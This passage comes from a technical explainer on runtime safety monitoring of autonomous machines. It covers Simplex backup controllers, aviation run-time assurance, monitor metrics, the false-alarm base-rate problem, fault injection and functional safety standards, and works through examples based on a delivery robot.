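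The deadline is partly subjective because, as Jones and colleagues note, engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but must use their judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. If it begins when the robot touches the pedestrian, the limit is 1.05 seconds. If it begins when the robot has drifted half that far, because the pedestrian may then step into the road, the limit is about 0.75 seconds and the fast detector has no margin left. Jones and colleagues propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on distance, relative speed, acceleration and road conditions. Engineers inject a fault, measure how long the score takes to cross a set threshold, and use the shortest time they find.

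The detection time also has to be the worst case. In a safety manual for its microcontrollers, Texas Instruments (2024) requires each check to run often enough for the fault-tolerant time interval. A self-test that runs twice a second can miss a new fault for nearly half a second, however quickly each test finishes.

### A simple controller behind a capable one

Something still has to control the machine after the alarm. The Simplex architecture uses a decision module to switch between a capable controller that engineers cannot fully verify and a simpler one that they can.

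*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, one slow but proven correct and the other fast but unproven. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not alter them, then checks that the list is in order. If the answer is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore always correct and usually arrives quickly.

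Steering commands are harder to check, because it may be impossible to tell whether one is correct. The decision module instead checks whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety after the command. If so, the module allows the command, even if it is a poor one. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the simple controller can bring the machine to safety.

Suppose the delivery robot's simple controller can only brake. At 1.5 m/s, the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop, as at the garage exit. The decision module runs ten times a second, so the robot covers 0.15 metres between checks. If a wall is 1.4 metres ahead, the robot will be 1.25 metres away at the next check and can still stop, so the planner keeps control. If the wall is 1.3 metres ahead, the robot would be 1.15 metres away at the next check, too close to stop, so the module has to switch to the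 simple controller now.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new when the aircraft was introduced, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary controller can stabilise.

A recoverable region is hard to calculate, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on safe switching. The region also changes with the machine's behaviour. On wet leaves, where the robot slows at 1.2 m/s², it needs 1.39 metres to stop, and a decision module that still assumes a stopping distance of 1.2 metres will switch too late.

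Physical damage has the same effect. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that estimates how far the machine's behaviour has departed from its model. The backup takes over when that estimate exceeds a threshold, or when the machine is about to leave the recoverable region. The backup can tolerate limited damage, such as extra friction from a bent wheel. But the method assumes that all sensors and actuators work, so it does not cover a dead motor.

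Simple backups also tend to be blunt. In an earlier design, Perception Simplex, a conventional laser-scanner program with provable detection limits overrides the learned driving software when that software misses an obstacle, but it can only order a full stop. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) adds an intermediate step. The safety program sends the driving software the limit that its plan would have broken and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the check and stops otherwise. Replanning uses some of the time available to react, so it helps only when the danger is still some way off.

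### Run-time assurance for aircraft

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns this idea into a standard. Aviation authorities normally expect evidence from the development process that each piece of software will work as intended, which is difficult to produce for a neural network. The standard offers the alternative of leaving the complex function unproven and limiting what it can do. ASTM also allows manufacturers to combine the two approaches.

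Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe the architecture as it stood in the draft of this edition:

- An input manager checks data from unproven sources before the other safety components use them.
- A safety monitor watches the complex function, the aircraft's behaviour, or both.
- One or more recovery functions can keep the aircraft in a safe state.
- A switch passes on commands from either the complex function or the recovery function that the monitor selects.

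The most useful addition to Simplex is coverage. Designers list the conditions in which the complex function is meant to work, such as a range of speeds. For each condition, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must develop it or forbid operation in that condition. For the delivery robot, this would rule out a ramp too steep for its brakes, even if the planner handles the ramp well and the monitor works perfectly.

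Several monitors may raise alarms at the same time and call for different responses. The draft requires the monitor to send the switch a single unambiguous choice, based on a clear order of priority, but leaves the designer to decide that order.

Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020), in *SOTER on ROS*, had already built such an ordering for robots. In their simulation, two delivery robots each had monitors for collisions, leaving the permitted area and low battery, in that order of priority. So a robot that was low on battery and about to meet the other robot would wait first and recharge later. Each monitor checked ahead along the planned route. In a separate test, checking two waypoints ahead instead of one kept a drone farther from the walls. The developers still had to combine the monitors' decisions by hand.

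### Rules and probabilities in R2U2

A single reading over a limit is rarely reliable enough to trigger the switch. R2U2, short for "Realizable, Responsive, and Unobtrusive Unit", is a monitor for aircraft and drones that combines temporal logic with Bayesian diagnosis. An early paper, *Towards Real-time, On-board, Hardware-supported Sensor and Software Health Management*, demonstrated it on flight data from NASA's Swift drone. The monitor only reads data from the flight software, so that software doesn't need a costly recertification.

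*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) connects R2U2 to a switch modelled on F3269. In the simulation, a neural network uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway's centre line. One temporal rule allows implausible heading estimates that last less than two seconds, and another raises an alarm if a large heading error lasts about ten seconds. The possible fallbacks range from estimating the aircraft's position from its past movement to stopping and contacting a remote operator.

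The researchers also studied dirt on the camera lens. Spots in many parts of the image did not affect the network, but spots near the horizon or the front wheel could make it fail. Their monitor compares the position of the dirt with a map of these sensitive areas, so a harmless spot does not stop the aircraft. The paper describes the design and the analysis behind it but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. This case study did not use the Bayesian part of R2U2.

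A Bayesian network calculates the probability of each fault from how common the faults are and what symptoms they cause. Suppose encoder faults on the delivery robot are three times as common as winding faults, and the gyroscope shows a turn in 95% of winding faults but only 2% of encoder faults. If the right encoder reads low and the gyroscope shows a turn, the winding fault gets a weight of 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 and the encoder fault 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. The probability of a winding fault is then 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.06), or 94%, even though it is the rarer fault.

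Kulkarni and Schumann's *Beyond Dynamic Bayesian Networks* shows why the order of symptoms matters too. In a simulated drone, a bad bearing and a damaged winding both raise the motor's current and then its temperature. Once the motor is hot, the network gives both faults a high probability and cannot tell them apart. A temporal rule separates them by checking which fault's probability rose first.

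The paper's formula requires one suspicion to last 20 seconds and both together to last another 10, and the accompanying text gives even longer periods. This is far too slow for choosing the delivery robot's first response, but it could help decide what the robot does after it has stopped.

R2U2 can also return "maybe". For example, a rule might require a drone to climb to 300 feet within 20 seconds. Five seconds after take-off, the drone has neither met nor broken the rule, so the result is "maybe". Kulkarni and Schumann suggest that the drone could then continue if the extra risk is justified. A result of "false" would end the mission immediately.

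### A ladder of responses

A machine that can only drive normally or stop will often stop unnecessarily. The table lists five responses, from mildest to most drastic.

| Response | Example on the delivery robot | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with a warning | The motor draws slightly more current than last month, so the robot finishes its round and requests an inspection | Everything needed for normal driving |
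| Slow down | Its two position estimates disagree, so it keeps to 0.5 m/s | Steering, brakes and obstacle detection |
| Reconfigure | The right encoder fails, so it calculates the wheel's speed from the motor's voltage and current | A substitute that is accurate enough |
| Pull over | It loses the supervisor's signal, so it drives to the edge of the pavement and waits | Steering, obstacle detection and a suitable place within reach |
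| Stop in place | The right wheel slows beside a pedestrian | Brakes |

Stopping in place comes last because it demands the least of the machine. It is not always the safest response.

Diagnosis narrows the choice by showing what still works. The cracked joint and the faulty encoder give the same speed reading and residual. If the encoder is faulty, the robot can switch to the calculated speed and carry on, perhaps more slowly. If the joint is cracked, the wheel really is slow, and the calculated speed would be wrong because the equation still uses the old resistance. If the robot cannot distinguish the two faults in the time available, it should brake.

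*Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles* (Forrai, Neelgundmath et al.) lists three emergency manoeuvres for a car: stop in the lane, move to the emergency lane and stop, or move to the emergency lane and drive slowly to the nearest garage. Each needs more working equipment than the one before but leaves the car in a better place.

The diagnosis of a fault can change whether a car should pull over or stop in its lane. In an invented example, a car that stops in a live motorway lane has a 0.1% chance per minute of being hit, and help takes 15 minutes to arrive, so the total risk is about 1.5%. On the hard shoulder, the chance is 0.005% per minute, or less than 0.1% in total. If one of several cameras has failed, changing lanes might add a risk of 0.1%, so pulling over is much safer. If the steering is failing, changing lanes might carry a risk of 5%, so the car should stop where it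 is with its hazard lights on.

The best minimal risk condition also depends on the location. A tunnel without a hard shoulder leaves fewer options, so a car that detects a worsening fault before entering one should pull over immediately.

A drone in flight has no equivalent of a ground vehicle's stop. If it cuts its motors at 50 metres, it hits the ground after about three seconds. Hovering drains the battery and requires working rotors and a usable position estimate. Its fallbacks might therefore run from flying home to landing at the nearest clear site, with a deliberate crash as the last resort.

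Nagarajan and colleagues describe ALAADy, a German Aerospace Center project that uses this last resort. If the cargo aircraft crosses a virtual boundary, the safety system ends the flight to keep it from reaching a populated area. Crashing is safer only because the aircraft flies over unpopulated land, so the safety argument depends on the route as well as the monitor.

The machine can call a person alongside any of these responses, but the call cannot replace them. The person may not answer in time, as the backlog of requests at Waymo in San Francisco illustrated, so the machine needs a state in which it can wait safely.

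### Keeping options open while a language model decides

Some anomalies take longer to judge than a short time budget allows. For example, a delivery drone that sees an unfamiliar object near its landing pad may have to work out whether the object matters. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that gives this task to a language model and plans a flight path that allows for the model's delay.

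A fast check runs continuously. An object detector describes the scene in words, and a small language model converts the description into a list of numbers. The check compares this list with lists stored from normal flights and raises an alarm if none is similar enough. The threshold lets through about 95% of the normal scenes used to set it. On the drone's own computer, the two steps took about 0.05 seconds.

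The alarm starts a slower check, in which a larger language model assesses whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, selects a recovery option, such as landing in a field. Meanwhile, the planner keeps those options reachable by calculating a path to each recovery area and making all the paths identical for as long as the check might take. The drone can therefore fly the shared part before the check finishes. In practice, it usually slows down during this time.

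In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the recovery area that the language model had chosen. It did so in 23% of cases with an earlier planner that ignored the model's delay, and in 15% with one that started planning a recovery only after the danger was detected. The researchers also flew a real drone, which landed normally despite an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground and diverted when another drone occupied its landing pad.

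The 100% result shows that the planner works, but it does not measure how well the language model chose. In a separate test on written descriptions of air-taxi scenes, the best model, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, chose a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and would have let the aircraft continue in the other 11%. It also chose a fallback in 10% of harmless anomalies.

The planner's guarantee also holds only if the answer arrives in time. The simulation assumed a delay of at most 1.5 seconds. In the timing tests for the real drone, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. A car travelling at 15 m/s would cover about 47 metres while waiting for GPT-3.5 and 283 metres while waiting for GPT-4, and would have to keep every recovery option open over that distance.

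A version of the fast check that compared camera images directly with stored ones, without describing them in words, raised false alarms on 5% of normal driving scenes. The rate rose to 57% when the stored images came from other routes, because the check flagged harmless differences in appearance as anomalies.

Newer language models have since replaced those in the study, so its accuracy and delay figures are out of date. The system still needs a firm upper limit on the delay, especially when the model runs on a remote server. Sinha and colleagues did not specify what the machine should do if no answer arrives within that limit. In some of the Simplex designs described in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, the machine follows a stored safe sequence of commands if a safety check runs out of time. The equivalent for AESOP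 would be to take the most cautious option still available.

### Switching back too soon

Once the backup has made the robot safe, the capable controller can often resume. But if both handovers use the same limit, the backup slows the robot, the capable controller takes over and speeds up, and the backup has to intervene again a moment later. Engineers call this chattering. It wears out the brakes, and the robot's jerky movement is hard for pedestrians to predict.

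The remedy is similar to the separate restart limit for rain. If the backup takes over 1.2 metres from an obstacle, the planner might regain control only after the distance has stayed above 2 metres for two seconds. Each controller also needs the current speed and steering angle when it takes over, or the handover can cause a jolt.

After some faults, the robot should not return to normal operation automatically. If the cracked joint opens only when the motor is hot, stopping lets the motor cool and the residual disappears. If the robot then set off again, the motor would heat up and the robot could veer towards another pedestrian. After such an alarm, the robot should stay in its degraded mode until a technician has inspected the motor, even if every reading looks normal.

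### When the monitor or the backup fails

A crashed monitor can't raise an alarm, so every monitor needs its own heartbeat signal, and the motor controllers should brake if that signal stops. Forrai and colleagues apply a similar rule to a car's whole backup system, including its sensors. If diagnostics detect a failure there, the main controller is instructed to carry out an emergency manoeuvre while it still can, because the car can no longer rely on its backup.

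A backup can also fail unnoticed because the machine hardly ever uses it. The delivery robot could test its backup each morning by feeding the monitor a false residual and checking that the brakes engage. A fault that appears just after the test would still go undetected for almost a day.

Adding a second channel helps only if the system can tell which channel has failed. Forrai and colleagues give the reliability of a pair with diagnostics, assuming a perfect switch, as

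R² + 2c·R·(1 − R)

Here R is the probability that each channel keeps working for a given time, and c is the probability that the diagnostics identify and disconnect a faulty one. If R is 0.99 and c is 1, the pair fails with a probability of 0.01%. If c falls to 0.9, this rises to 0.21%, about 20 times as high. If c is 0.5, the formula reduces to R, so the pair is no more reliable than a single channel.

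The formula also assumes that the channels fail independently. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) points out that a Simplex arrangement does not establish independence by itself. The safety case has to examine everything the two channels share, including sensors, power, processors, memory and communication. Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or prevent it from running on time.

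On the delivery robot, the planner and the backup may run on separate processors but share a battery. If the battery fails, neither can brake electrically. A spring-loaded brake that is held open by power solves this problem, because it engages when the power is lost. This approach doesn't work for a drone, because its rotors need power to keep it in the air.

Sharing information between the channels can create new common faults. *Synergistic Simplex* lets the safety program use lane markings found by the learned driving software, which safety standards normally forbid. Bansal and colleagues set conditions for this, based on how faults can spread between functions. They treat lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. But both may use the same sensors, so mud on a lens could both hide an obstacle and distort the lane markings.

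## Measuring whether a monitor works

Suppose a monitor on the delivery robot classifies each second of driving as normal or anomalous, and one dangerous anomaly, lasting a single second, occurs per 1,000 hours. Only one second in 3.6 million is then anomalous, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.99997% accurate while missing every dangerous anomaly. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* warns that accuracy can mislead when a dataset is unbalanced, as it is here.

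The table compares this silent monitor with one that detects the anomaly but also flags 0.1% of normal windows.

| Measure | Definition | Silent monitor | Monitor that raises alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of windows judged correctly | 99.99997% | 99.9% |
| Detection rate, or recall | Share of anomalies that trigger an alarm | 0% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of normal windows that trigger an alarm | 0% | 0.1% |
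| Precision | Share of alarms that are genuine | No alarms to count | 0.03% |

A fifth measure, detection delay, is the time from the start of an anomaly to the alarm. The average delay is a poor guide to safety, because an alarm that comes too late is as bad as none. When the robot's right wheel slows beside a pedestrian, the robot has 1.05 seconds to detect the fault, decide what to do and brake. Deciding and braking take 0.7 seconds, which leaves 0.35 seconds for detection. Suppose a monitor detects 98 of 100 test faults, but takes longer than 0.35 seconds to detect 12 of those 98. Its detection rate is 98%, but it detects only 86% of the faults in time.

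Testers also have to decide whether to count safety flags or incidents, since counting flags can make a few incidents look like a large sample. *Alpha* (2026), a study of robot arms controlled by language models, reports 124 safety flags in one set of runs, all from attempts to reach outside the robot's workspace. The flags came from only two incidents, which together lasted 602 simulation steps.

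### 3,600 false alarms for each true one

With one dangerous anomaly in every 3.6 million windows, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 3,600 false alarms for each anomaly. This is the base-rate problem: when an event is rare, false alarms on even a tiny share of normal windows outnumber it. Better detection cannot help, because this monitor already misses nothing.

A typical test set hides the problem. On 1,000 anomalous windows and 1,000 normal ones, the same monitor would raise about one false alarm and have a precision of 99.9%. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 3.6 million for half of its alarms on the pavement to be genuine.

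One supervisor watching 20 such robots would receive 72 false alarms an hour, or one every 50 seconds, and about one genuine alarm every 50 hours. A supervisor who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 3,600 times out of 3,601, so the loss of trust that Gupta and colleagues describe would be a reasonable response to such a monitor.

Automatic responses don't rely on a tired supervisor, but false alarms still trigger them. If every alarm stops a car in its lane, the monitor causes 3,600 needless stops for each danger it handles. If one of those stops leads to a collision as serious as the one prevented, the monitor provides no net safety benefit.

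### Fewer alarms, or cheaper ones

Requiring three anomalous windows in a row would remove nearly all the false alarms if they were independent, but they tend to come in bursts. If a false alarm has a 30% chance of continuing into the next second, the 3,600 flagged windows form about 2,520 bursts, of which about 227 last three seconds or more. The rule therefore cuts false alarms by a factor of about 16, but it adds two seconds of delay and would miss the one-second anomaly. It is better suited to gradual faults, such as a motor wearing out, than to faults that need an immediate response, such as a wheel slowing beside a pedestrian.

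Taking the robot's surroundings into account can reduce the number of stops without adding delay. Suppose the robot makes an emergency stop only when somebody is within two metres, which happens during 5% of its driving time. If false alarms are equally likely at any moment, 3,600 needless stops fall to about 180. However, the safety case then depends on the sensor that detects people.

Severity thresholds make false alarms less disruptive. A moderate anomaly score might slow the robot for five seconds, while only a high score stops it. At 3.6 false alarms an hour, the robot would spend 18 seconds of each hour slowed down. Gupta and colleagues suggest estimating how risky a state is and triggering an emergency stop based on how long or how often the robot is in it.

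They also suggest a model that learns which alarms an operator dismisses and then suppresses similar ones. This would reduce the operator's workload, but with so few genuine alarms the model would learn almost entirely from false ones. Dismissing a genuine alarm out of habit could also lead the model to suppress similar genuine ones.

### Comparing the machine with and without its monitor

All these measures describe the alarms, whereas a safety case is about what happens to people. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore compare the whole system with and without its monitor. They give each test a safety score and a mission score, which reflects how much of its job the machine completed, and average both over many tests:

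- Safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- Residual hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor
- Availability cost = mission score without the monitor − mission score with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard that imperfect perception causes without a monitor. If that total is 0.02, no monitor can achieve a safety gain above 0.02.

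Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 simulated trips. A trip without a collision scores 1 for safety, and a delivered parcel scores 1 for the mission. Without a monitor, 20 trips end in a collision and 980 in a delivery. The monitor prevents 15 of the collisions by stopping the robot, but it also stops 100 trips that would have ended in a delivery.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
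| Collisions | 20 | 5 |
| Deliveries | 980 | 880 |
| Average safety score | 0.980 | 0.995 |
| Average mission score | 0.980 | 0.880 |

The safety gain is 0.015, the residual hazard is 0.005 if perfect perception would prevent every collision, and the availability cost is 0.1. If a supervisor could get 90 of the 100 needlessly stopped robots moving again, the availability cost would fall to 0.01. If two of the needless stops caused new collisions, the safety gain would fall to 0.013. Neither change would affect the monitor's detection rate or false-alarm rate.

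Guerin and colleagues show how much the choice of scores matters. In a driving simulator, they had a pedestrian step out from between parked cars in front of a car with a learned pedestrian detector, and ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. The monitor checked the image's contrast and whether objects appeared too suddenly, and any alarm stopped the car.

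| Scoring method | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each image: did the monitor detect the detector's errors? | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Each drive: did the car hit the pedestrian, and how long did it keep moving? | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors with little downside when it was scored on individual images. Over whole drives, however, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the car's running time by 80%. A drive consisted of up to 220 images, and one false alarm was enough to end it. If each image had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 89% of 220-image drives would contain at least one.

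The 80% figure also depends on the assumption that a stopped car never sets off again, and the safety result depends on the simulated car stopping instantly. A test with realistic braking and restarts would probably show a smaller loss of availability and a smaller safety gain.

Safety gain can be negative. In the same paper, a monitor for a drone's emergency landing rejected candidate landing areas that seemed to contain a road or building. Rejecting a good area could leave the drone with nowhere safe to land. The safety gain fell from 0.805 to 0.108 when the researchers scored the landing area the drone finally chose instead of each rejection.

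### How later studies use these measures

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied simplified versions of the measures to software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They calculated each measure as a share of all images. Safety gain was the share that the software misread and the monitor rejected, residual hazard was the share that the software misread and the monitor accepted, and availability cost was the share that the software read correctly and the monitor rejected.

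| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Aircraft position and attitude against the operational design domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Image properties, such as brightness | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Signals inside the learned model | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

The three monitors caught largely different errors, so their combined gain was nearly the sum of their separate gains. Together they caught about half of the errors but rejected 39% of the images the software had read correctly. Dario and colleagues consider the resulting availability too low for safety-critical systems.

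Their tests with damaged images show why the measures should be read together. With light random noise, the monitor of image properties left no residual hazard. However, its safety gain of 0.319 and availability cost of 0.679 add up to 0.998, so it rejected nearly every image.

The simplification makes the measures easy to calculate, but it ignores timing, which made a big difference in the pedestrian test. An aircraft might manage well if the monitor rejected every third image and badly if it rejected all the images in the last ten seconds, yet the availability cost could be the same in both cases.

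Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, kept the formulas but changed what counted as an error. They first counted every object that a car's camera software missed, then counted only the stopped cars it missed that would lead to a collision. Under the first definition, two of the monitors did no better than one that raised alarms at random. Under the second, a neural network had the highest safety gain, 0.0048, with an availability cost of 0.77. The researchers' own monitor had an availability cost of only 0.03 but a safety gain of zero.

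Salvi and colleagues attribute the zero to limited room for improvement, because they had already restricted the camera software to conditions in which it worked reliably. That may be right, but a monitor that prevents none of the hazardous errors in a scenario cannot be used to support a claim about that scenario. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but in the published figures for the first count, the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47. Small differences between the monitors therefore mean little.

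### Injecting faults

Dangerous faults are too rare to wait for, so engineers test monitors with fault injection. They insert a chosen fault at a known time and record whether the monitor detects it, how quickly, and what happens to the machine.

The fault can be physical or simulated. Engineers could imitate the cracked joint in the delivery robot's motor by raising the resistance from 0.5 to 0.8 ohm in a simulation, or by wiring a 0.3-ohm resistor in series with the winding on a real robot. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) describes a simulator for robot failures such as a dead joint, a loose joint, a noisy sensor, a slowly drifting sensor and a delayed command. The simulator changes the robot's mechanics and sensor feedback instead of just adding noise to the control signals.

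Each scenario should ideally run four times, with and without the fault and with and without the monitor. The run with neither is the baseline. The run with only the fault shows whether the fault is dangerous, the run with only the monitor reveals false alarms, and the run with both shows whether the monitor helps.

Testers also need to check that each fault took effect, or they may conclude that a monitor missed a fault that never occurred. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) included this check in their tests on simulated robot arms. Their faults included swapping the objects in an instruction, delaying the commands to one arm, and releasing an object before the receiver was ready. They planned 74 combinations of task, control software and fault type, and obtained valid evidence for 63. In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task despite a safety violation, so a test that recorded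 only task success would have passed them.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests combine a simulated world with the real computer that will control the machine. They capture timing problems that a pure simulation can miss. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran driving software on such a set-up while they dropped camera frames, misaligned sensors and flipped bits in the processors. The table gives the share of successful runs for software with separate perception, planning and control.

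| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames dropped | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

The campaign tested the driving software, not a monitor, but its results show where a monitor's threshold should be. An alarm at 5% dropped frames might be early enough for a car following another, but an overtaking car needs the alarm well below 5%, or a rule against overtaking while frames are missing.

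Yuan and Kurdahi also trained a language model to write scenarios that reproduce the effects of such faults, and estimate that this makes preparation 72 times faster. The scenarios followed the main trends, but for overtaking with 10% of frames dropped, they gave a success rate of 62%, compared with 55% in the hardware test, which made the fault look less dangerous.

Where engineers inject a fault also affects the result. Tsai and Hariri injected faults near checkpoints, forbidden areas and points where fuel was tight, to see whether their monitor would react before the mission became impossible to save. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the resulting detection rate applies only to faults selected this way, not to faults that occur at random moments.

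### How many faults are enough

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If a monitor misses a share p of faults, the chance that it detects n independent faults without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This value of p is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate.

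| Faults injected, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To show that a monitor misses fewer than one fault in 1,000, engineers need to test it on about 3,000 relevant faults without a miss. If it misses one, they need about 4,740. Zhou and colleagues' drone detector missed no faults in simulated tests of 20 flights each, but a detector that misses one fault in seven could also get through 20 flights without a miss.

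The trials must also be independent. Injecting the same cracked joint 3,000 times at the same speed on the same pavement is closer to one trial than to 3,000. Likewise, 3,000 video frames from ten scenes are closer to ten trials. Engineers have to vary the fault's severity and timing, the load, the slope and the weather to match the robot's actual use. If the safety case makes a separate claim for each of ten types of fault, it needs about 30,000 injections.

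If a dangerous anomaly occurs once per 1,000 hours of driving, collecting 3,000 natural ones would take three million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots working ten hours a day would need 300 days, and changing the monitor during that time would cast doubt on the earlier results. False alarms are easier to measure because ordinary driving is enough. About 3,000 hours without a needless stop would support a claim of fewer than one per 1,000 hours, if those hours include the cobbles, hills and hot afternoons that tend to cause false alarms.

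Some statisticians try to reduce the amount of testing needed by combining test results with earlier evidence, such as how engineers developed the system. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), which reviews such work on autonomous vehicles, notes that earlier evidence can help but the method must avoid optimistic bias. Conservative Bayesian inference, a common safeguard, uses the least favourable assumptions that the earlier evidence allows.

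### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

The statistics apply only to faults like those in the test. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) explains that whether an injected software fault is representative depends on how the engineers changed the code, where they changed it, what activates the fault, its context and the failure it causes. A fault can be useful for testing software even if it doesn't resemble any that would remain once the software is in service.

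*On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* examined whether injected faults resemble those that remain in finished software, using more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems. Up to 72% of the injected faults were unrepresentative, because the systems' ordinary regression tests consistently detected them. Such faults would rarely reach a finished product, so a monitor that catches them may still miss the subtler ones that do.

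Hardware faults raise a similar problem. The series resistor reproduces the cracked joint's higher resistance, but not the crack opening as the motor warms up. A monitor that detects a sudden jump of 0.3 ohm may miss a resistance that comes and goes. Because a monitor reacts only to symptoms, engineers can inject a range of symptoms without reproducing every cause. This works for any fault whose readings fall within that range, but someone still has to know what a real fault's readings look like.

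Simulated data also differs from real data. In *RflyMAD*, Le and colleagues (2023) trained a detector to recognise when a drone motor had lost some thrust. It classified 63% of real-flight samples correctly after training on pure simulation, and 56% after training only on hardware-in-the-loop data. Half of the samples contained a fault, so guessing would have scored 50%. Adding a tenth of the available real-flight training data raised both figures to about 96%.

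This shows that a small amount of real data can be very valuable. However, the researchers also created the real-flight faults, by altering signals in the drone's autopilot software, so the result does not show that the detector would recognise a motor that had failed naturally.

Field tests can check whether a failure found in simulation also occurs on a real vehicle. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes a field test with a real drone designed for each failure found in simulation. The results mostly matched. In one test, the drone failed to respond to a command to return to its launch point, as it had in simulation. Two tests that differed from the simulation involved the drone's virtual boundary and its failsafe. A safety case should not rest on simulation alone for functions like these, since the drone depends on them after an alarm.

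### What field data add

Records from machines in service show which faults occur and how often. Suppose engineers inject 500 cracked joints and 500 worn bearings, and the monitor detects 99% of the joints and 60% of the bearings, or about 80% overall. If repair records show that bearings account for nine out of ten motor faults, the expected detection rate in service is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 99%, or about 64%. Diagnostic coverage, a measure in functional safety standards, uses a similar weighting.

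Misses are harder to find in field data because nothing marks when the monitor overlooked a fault. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* points out that the correct answer is often unavailable during operation, so engineers have to record the sensor data and label it afterwards. For the delivery robot, technicians could measure the winding resistance of every motor at its yearly service, since inspecting only those that had triggered an alarm would reveal false alarms but no misses. A high resistance with no earlier alarm would indicate a miss.

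Engineers can also use the records to replay months of ordinary driving through a new version of the monitor and count its false alarms before release. Replay works less well for judging the response, because the robot's recorded motion doesn't change when the new monitor raises an alarm. After release, engineers can test the claim in service with the safety performance indicators that Ratiu and colleagues describe, for example by counting how often a motor fails without warning.

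Field records can be ambiguous about which kinds of failure occurred. In such cases, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) advises assessors to use the lowest confidence that any possible reading of the data allows. In one example with two failures of uncertain type, that confidence stayed at zero no matter how many failure-free results followed.

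Evidence also loses value when the machine moves to a new place. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much of an autonomous vehicle's record still counts after a move like this. In its worked example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old context counted for only as much as about 120 in the new one, even though difficult scenarios were less common in the new context.

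## How monitors fit functional safety standards

Functional safety standards let a manufacturer subtract the dangerous failures a monitor detects from the total, provided that the machine reacts to each alarm in time and there is good evidence of how often the monitored part fails. For example, if a monitor detects 99% of a motor drive's dangerous failures and these conditions are met, only the remaining 1% count. Engineers have such evidence for transistors and current sensors but none for how often unfamiliar street scenes occur, so the safety case for a detector of those scenes needs a different argument.

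| Standard | Edition | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 2010 | Electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry |
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles other than mopeds |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Hazards in road vehicles when nothing is broken |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Artificial intelligence in road vehicles |
| ISO 13849-1 | 2023 | Safety-related parts of machine controls |
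| ISO 10218 | 2025 | Industrial robots and their applications |

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 for road vehicles. Committees have been working on third editions of both, which may change some of their figures. A pavement delivery robot is not a road vehicle under ISO 26262, so its maker would start from IEC 61508 or ISO 13849, but ISO 26262 has the clearest numerical targets for monitors.

### From hazards to integrity levels

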